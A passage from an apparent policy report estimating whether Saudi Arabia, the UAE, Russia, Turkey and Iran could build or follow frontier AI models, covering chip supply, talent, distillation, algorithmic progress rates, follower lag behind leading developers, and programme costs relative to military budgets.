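HUMAIN's plan of October 2026 covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) breaks it down:

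| Part of the plan | Power | Chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, from late 2026 | 14 MW | about 6,000 | HUMAIN's cloud |
| Vera Rubin, June 2027 | 50 MW | about 15,000 | Unnamed US customer |
| Vera Rubin, July or August 2027 | 20 MW | about 6,000 | HUMAIN's cloud |

The Rubin chips are divided between the two users in proportion to power, and both Rubin projects still depend on final agreements. The figures are consistent with HUMAIN's other announcements, since adding 14 and 20 megawatts to the 1.1 already running gives the 35.1 megawatts that HUMAIN plans for its cloud by 2027.

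The American customer gets 60 per cent of the power and an even larger share of the computing, because its Rubin chips are newer. By Nvidia's published specifications, a Rubin chip does eight or nine times as much 8-bit work as an H100. On that basis, the whole plan comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the American customer gets about two-thirds of them. HUMAIN's cloud would have about 70,000 by late 2027, somewhat fewer than xAI used for Grok 4 more than two years earlier. To train a model on them, HUMAIN would have to take them away from ministries and companies.

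Foreign companies are the main users elsewhere too. *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, a company announcement from November 2025, describes a project with xAI for a site of more than 500 megawatts that would help train future Grok models. It also describes up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, which Amazon's cloud business would install and manage. The first customer for a planned 360-megawatt campus at Neom is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027 (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

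### The Emirati models

The United Arab Emirates began earlier and aimed more directly at making models. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. By the same formula, training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 per cent of GPT-4's total. It topped the main ranking of open-weight models and performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an impressive result for a small country.

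The runs then largely stopped growing. Later Falcon models were much smaller, with up to 34 billion parameters in 2025, and were designed for efficiency. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released the 32-billion-parameter K2 Think in September 2025, but built it on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December the university released K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 12 trillion fragments. Its training took 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more than Falcon 180B and a hundredth of Grok 4. These models do well for their size, and their makers disclose an unusual amount about how they trained them, but they rank far below the leaders. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from the Emirates.

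Lack of permission may have held the Emirates back in 2024 and 2025, when advanced chips needed licences and few arrived. Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American ones have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) identifies the two as G42 and Core42. It says that eight American companies have approval with no such deadline, and that Washington can revise the whole arrangement quickly.

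This is an odd bargain for a state that wants its own model, because the easiest way for its national champion to get lasting access to chips is to stop being a national company. The government's own agencies are exempt from the condition, so a laboratory inside a ministry could still buy the chips it needs, at least until the rule changes. It will take a year or two to find out whether such a laboratory would produce anything like Falcon's early success at a hundred times the size.

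### People, know-how, data and management

Every Western newcomer that reached the top was led by people from the existing leaders. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and former DeepMind and OpenAI staff helped to found xAI. These people succeeded partly because they could raise money, not only because of their experience. Chinese developers are the main exception, as they relied much more on people trained at home.

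Experience matters because developers no longer publish much of what makes a large run succeed, such as which mixtures of data work at scale, how to keep reinforcement learning stable, and what to do when a run on a hundred thousand chips starts to go wrong. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, so newcomers usually buy it by hiring them. But someone who left a leading laboratory in 2024 knows little of what it learned in 2026, so a state would have to keep hiring to stay current.

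The pay is high but not the largest cost. Hiring 50 senior researchers at Meta's prices, $100 million each over four years, would cost a state $1.25 billion a year. That is 0.7 per cent of Russia's 2025 military expenditure, 1.5 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, 4 per cent of Turkey's and 17 per cent of Iran's. Anthropic's development in 2025 cost more than four times as much. But each researcher would earn $25 million a year, about 800 times the Russian salary of $30,000 used earlier, and a defence ministry that paid foreigners that much would soon face complaints from its own scientists and generals.

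Such offers also work less well coming from a state, because it has no company shares to add to them and many researchers want to work with the best people in their field. MBZUAI seems to have accepted this, and in 2025 it opened laboratories for its large models in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi so that researchers did not have to move. Saudi Arabia could also open laboratories abroad, but a secret military programme could not.

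Data looks less decisive in these cases than governments tend to hope. Meta had billions of users' posts and xAI had everything written on X, but the two got very different results at about the same time. National archives and company records like Aramco's help a model with local languages and specialized work. For programming and reasoning, developers need experts to write tasks with checkable answers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a share in a data company, which suggests it felt short of such tasks, though it probably wanted the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, just as much.

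Management is the best remaining explanation for Llama 4. Meta had chips, money, data and talented people, but it still trained a disappointing family of models while a two-year-old company overtook it. Outsiders can't observe management, so this conclusion rests on ruling out other causes, and a bad technical choice or bad luck could produce the same result. Amazon and Microsoft, with even more money and many chips of their own, have also relied mainly on other companies' models. If firms this capable find it difficult, a ministry opening its first AI laboratory should not assume it will do better.

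### Did the Gulf states choose not to compete?

One objection is that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates don't show whether money can buy a leading model, because they never tried to buy one. On this view, they sell energy, and data centres let them sell it at a higher price. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes a local company, DataVolt, that is rushing to finish a $1 billion data centre so that it can sell computing abroad. A data centre's owner can earn income whichever AI developer wins. HUMAIN's stake in xAI follows the same reasoning, since it gives the kingdom a share of a frontier developer without having to run one.

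This reply is largely right. Spending a few billion dollars, mostly on infrastructure, doesn't show what $20 billion a year would do. The Gulf cases are therefore weak evidence against the claim that money would be enough, much weaker than Meta's case.

The two states best placed to try have both looked closely at the business and put most of their effort into hosting. Their choice is still informative, although it was not entirely free. American companies have the easiest access to licences, and Washington attaches security conditions to Saudi Arabia's, so a data centre with an American tenant is the simplest kind to get approved. If Saudi Arabia later used such a site for its own military model, it would risk losing the next shipment of chips.

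Hosting could be a first step. Saudi engineers will learn to build and run large clusters, some of the experience xAI had to borrow from Tesla and SpaceX. They will learn less about training models, because the tenants do that work themselves and have strong reasons to keep it private.

### Would experts move to Russia or Iran?

Russia, by contrast, has recently been losing specialists. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, though many went on working for Russian employers from abroad. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, sold the Russian business and kept a foreign business with more than a thousand staff, many of them engineers who had left Russia. The parent, now called Nebius, plans to rent capacity at Neom, so some of the people best able to run a large Russian cluster may soon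 be running one in Saudi Arabia.

Russia still has strong AI talent at home. Yandex's Russian business and the state-controlled bank Sberbank both have teams that train their own language models, and Russian universities produce excellent mathematicians. Sudden access to chips would give these people a reason to stay, and might bring back some who left for lack of interesting work. It would do less to bring back those who left because of the war or conscription. Secret projects also usually restrict foreign travel, which matters to researchers who want the option of leaving.

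A foreigner who left a leading American company to join a Russian programme would be unlikely to return to their old career. Sanctions would complicate their pay, and taking their employer's methods with them could be a crime. Some people would still do it for money, conviction or family, and a few well-chosen recruits could save a programme months of failed experiments. But they would have to be senior, up to date and willing to move, and no such move from a leading laboratory to Russia is publicly known.

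Iran's position is worse. Many of its best computing graduates already live in North America and Europe, and American law forbids citizens and residents of the United States to work for the Iranian government without a licence. The work would also be dangerous. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the senior staff of a military AI project would have good reason to expect to be targeted too. Iran would have to rely on people already in the country, Iranians abroad willing to advise in secret, and methods that other developers publish.

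## The lower cost of following behind the leaders

All four states could spend less by following the leaders, partly by using published methods. A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leaders' experiments, and the computing needed for a given ability falls every year. On this view, the $19 billion to $50 billion estimated for a year's development in 2026 is the cost of being first, and a follower could pay far less. Chinese developers have competed this way for several years.

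### How followers save

Some of the saving comes from better algorithms and data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, so each fragment takes far less arithmetic. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text or text written by other models. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing per dollar of hardware at about 1.3 times a year, somewhat below the 1.49 in Epoch AI's trend figures.

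Followers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI gives an older example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even when the leaders keep the details secret, a follower that knows a method works can concentrate on it.

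Open-weight models save more, because a developer can skip pre-training and train one further on its own language or tasks.

The most disputed method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of the training computing. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model 69.7 per cent and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 28.9 per cent, so the method works less well for smaller models.

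Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which Epoch AI thinks may have yielded 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can make a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but probably can't remove it.

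### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates reported in *The Closing Window* (2026). The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold, or a halving every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar figures, a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models.

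Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold from models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200.

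Researchers usually measure the rate of progress by choosing a test score and finding the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Plotting these models' compute against their release dates gives a falling line, and its slope is the rate of progress. MIRI did this for several scores and found a median slope of 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores MIRI trusted most was 60-fold a year.

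The older estimates are lower partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training between 2012 and 2023, before reasoning methods and large-scale distillation. MIRI's figure includes both, so it better describes what a follower can achieve today. But each trend line is based on only a few data points, and developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

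Comparing a single pair of models can also mislead. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025, five months after Grok 4 scored 147. DeepSeek's model took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took 119 times as much. The gap is better explained by Grok 4 being inefficient for its size than by general progress, which would have to be more than 100,000-fold a year. Comparing two models from the same company gives a more modest rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies two- to fivefold progress a year.

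Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of them depend on the size of the run. The transformer design behind today's language models needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for newer methods, a state with small runs will gain less from copying the leaders than the estimates suggest. However, the paper's largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP, so it extrapolates a very long way. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress, in which case a follower would need the data as well as the method.

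### Repeating a $1 billion run

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a final training run, and a follower wants a model of the same ability t years later. If a is the yearly saving from algorithms and data, and h is the yearly gain in computing per dollar, the follower pays:

cost = $1 billion / (a × h)^t

The table uses 1.3 for h:

| Yearly saving from algorithms and data | One year later | Two years later |
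|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $385 million | $148 million |
| 3 times | $256 million | $66 million |
| 10 times | $77 million | $6 million |
| 20 times | $38 million | $1.5 million |

The lowest figures are hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that tenfold progress every year from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, even though the two models have much in common. A finance ministry would be safer planning on the threefold rate.

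The chips may not get cheaper as expected, either. H100 rents rose by about 60 per cent in the year to October 2026. With threefold progress and the same rented chips, the $1 billion run would have cost $540 million after a year instead of $256 million. All these sums cover only the final run.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is plausible. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula used for Aramco's model. To do that much computation in the reported chip-hours, the chips would have had to average 33 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

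The sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, according to the same report. If V3's final run took the same share of development computing as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full computing cost was between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries. DeepSeek also had to have the 2,048 H800 chips it used, which would cost about $100 million at $50,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that all of DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

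V3 is still good evidence that following the leaders is cheap. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth as many FLOP to train. If the two models were equally good, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level would have fallen nearly threefold a year. V3 was better, so the real rate must have been higher.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. There are several measurements for 2026, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its own results. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese.

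| Published in 2026 | Models | What was tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and software | 8 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| September | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

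How far a model appears to trail the leaders depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with American models two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it fixed its tests in advance and included some private ones. On one private test, in which the model rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

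Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best evidence for following the leaders. When it came out in July, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own results put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week after the release, British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

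The gap in cyber skills narrowed for a time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. A state that successfully copied the Chinese approach could therefore expect to be roughly half a year behind in most skills and further behind in some that armed forces care about.

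#### The gap in computers

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power at home. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's larger AI sites, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, two and a half times the price with current Nvidia chips. Colossus 2, the largest American campus, has 18 times as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

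Huawei can't easily make up the difference by producing more chips, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2026, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Horinger somewhat overstates the followers' disadvantage. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* describes a one-gigawatt site, already partly running, where Z.ai will train its models only on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek's plans suggest domestic chips are still a second choice for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips and use them only for inference.

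### What Russian, Turkish and Iranian developers start from

Developers in three of the four states already follow the leaders, mostly by adapting foreign open-weight models. In Russia, Yandex built its 2025 model YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and T-Bank's T-pro models also start from Qwen. Sberbank does more of the work itself. In November 2025 it released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which uses DeepSeek-V3's design but was trained from scratch on about 14 trillion tokens. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token, so the run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a 165th of Grok 4's total and close to that of V3, which was released eleven months earlier.

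Turkish models are smaller. The telephone company Turkcell adapted a 7-billion-parameter model from France's Mistral, and the online retailer Trendyol has built on Meta's Llama and, later, Qwen. The software company VNGRS trained its Kumru model from scratch, but the model has only 7.4 billion parameters, and training it on about 300 billion tokens took only about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

In Iran, researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on Llama 2, and the Part AI Research Center built Dorna on Llama 3. Sanctions didn't stop them from downloading American models. Both projects mostly improved Llama's Persian, and neither model is near the frontier in ability.

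So all these countries can take the cheap route, and GigaChat shows that Russia can also train a fairly large model itself. For many uses, a ministry could download GLM-5.3 and spend its money on the chips to run it, without training anything.

### When the leaders close the door

A follower depends on other developers for answers to train on and models to build on, and both became harder to get in 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects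 the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

If these accounts are right, some of the followers' efficiency came from the leaders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and argues that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. Those results are far from proof, since a developer that had simply neglected cyber training would get similar ones.

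The leaders can also delay selling their best models or sell them only to chosen customers, which would leave distillers to learn from older ones. Open-weight releases are an unreliable starting point because the companies that make them can stop. Meta moved away from open releases after Llama 4, and Alibaba has kept some of its recent models closed. A state would keep any model it had already downloaded, but without new releases its starting point would get older each year. A state could also catch up by stealing a leader's parameters, but it could hardly count on that when planning a budget.

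### If AI speeds up the leaders' research

A follower's lag could also grow if the leaders use their own models to speed up research. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

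Google DeepMind had reached a different result in October, finding no significant speed-up in its own progress although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing and more investment in the organisation. In late November, however, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The different results may reflect a real difference between the two companies or a difference in measures, since METR looked at well-specified tasks and DeepMind at an index of its own.

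When the leader speeds up, the effect on a follower depends on whether it speeds up too. Suppose the follower starts seven months behind and keeps its pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the follower's model would match the leader's from nine and a half months earlier, and the follower would need another 19 months to reach the level the leader had attained by then. If both doubled their pace, the lag would shrink to three and a half months.

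AI models will probably speed up followers' work less than leaders', because followers have weaker models and fewer chips to run them on, though distillation passes on some of the leaders' progress automatically. Measurements for 2026 don't yet show the gap clearly widening. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag of open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is too small a change to base a forecast on.

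### What a follower's programme would cost

At 2025 rates, the two listed Chinese developers spent $0.25 billion and $0.5 billion a year on development computing and staff. A tenth of Anthropic's development cost comes to $0.55 billion, which agrees well with the higher figure. The estimates below start from these amounts. The low figure triples each year, like OpenAI's computing bill, and the high figure stays at a tenth of Anthropic's development cost. The percentages are shares of military expenditure:

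| Year | Follower's cost | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.25–0.55 billion | 0.1–0.3% | 0.3–0.7% | 0.8–1.8% | 3.4–7.4% |
| 2026 | $0.75–1.9 billion | 0.4–0.9% | 0.9–2.3% | 2.3–5.9% | 11–27% |
| 2027 | $2.3–4.7 billion | 1.1–2.2% | 2.7–5.5% | 6.7–14% | 35–71% |

The cost of following rises even though any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, because the leaders keep improving and the follower has to keep up. A state new to the work would also pay more than Z.ai for the same result, or fall further behind, because Z.ai had years of experience and access to China's large pool of researchers.

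At October 2026 rental prices, the computing part of the 2027 programme would pay for about 70,000 to 150,000 H100s for the whole year, roughly the size of Horinger's fleet. Buying equivalent computing power would cost $2.3 billion to $4.7 billion with current Nvidia chips, or $6 billion to $12 billion with Chinese chips at Horinger's price.

Saudi Arabia could pay for this and, with American licences, get the chips. HUMAIN's current plans would be only slightly too small if it used its cloud for training instead of serving customers. Turkey could pay too, but the 2027 programme would cost between a third and nearly three-quarters of what its arms-industry fund received in 2025, which would leave less money for drones and aircraft. Russia has the money and some capable teams, but its federal AI project's budget for 2027 is less than a twentieth of the low estimate. It would also be competing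 for Huawei's chips with Chinese companies that can't get enough of them.

Iran couldn't sustain such a programme. It could try to reproduce a two-year-old frontier model, but a $66 million final run would probably need $300 million to $700 million of development computing, or 4 to 10 per cent of Iran's official military budget, and Iran can't legally buy the chips. Adapting the newest Chinese open-weight model would cost a small fraction of that, but Iran would be limited to the abilities of the models that Z.ai or Moonshot chose to release.
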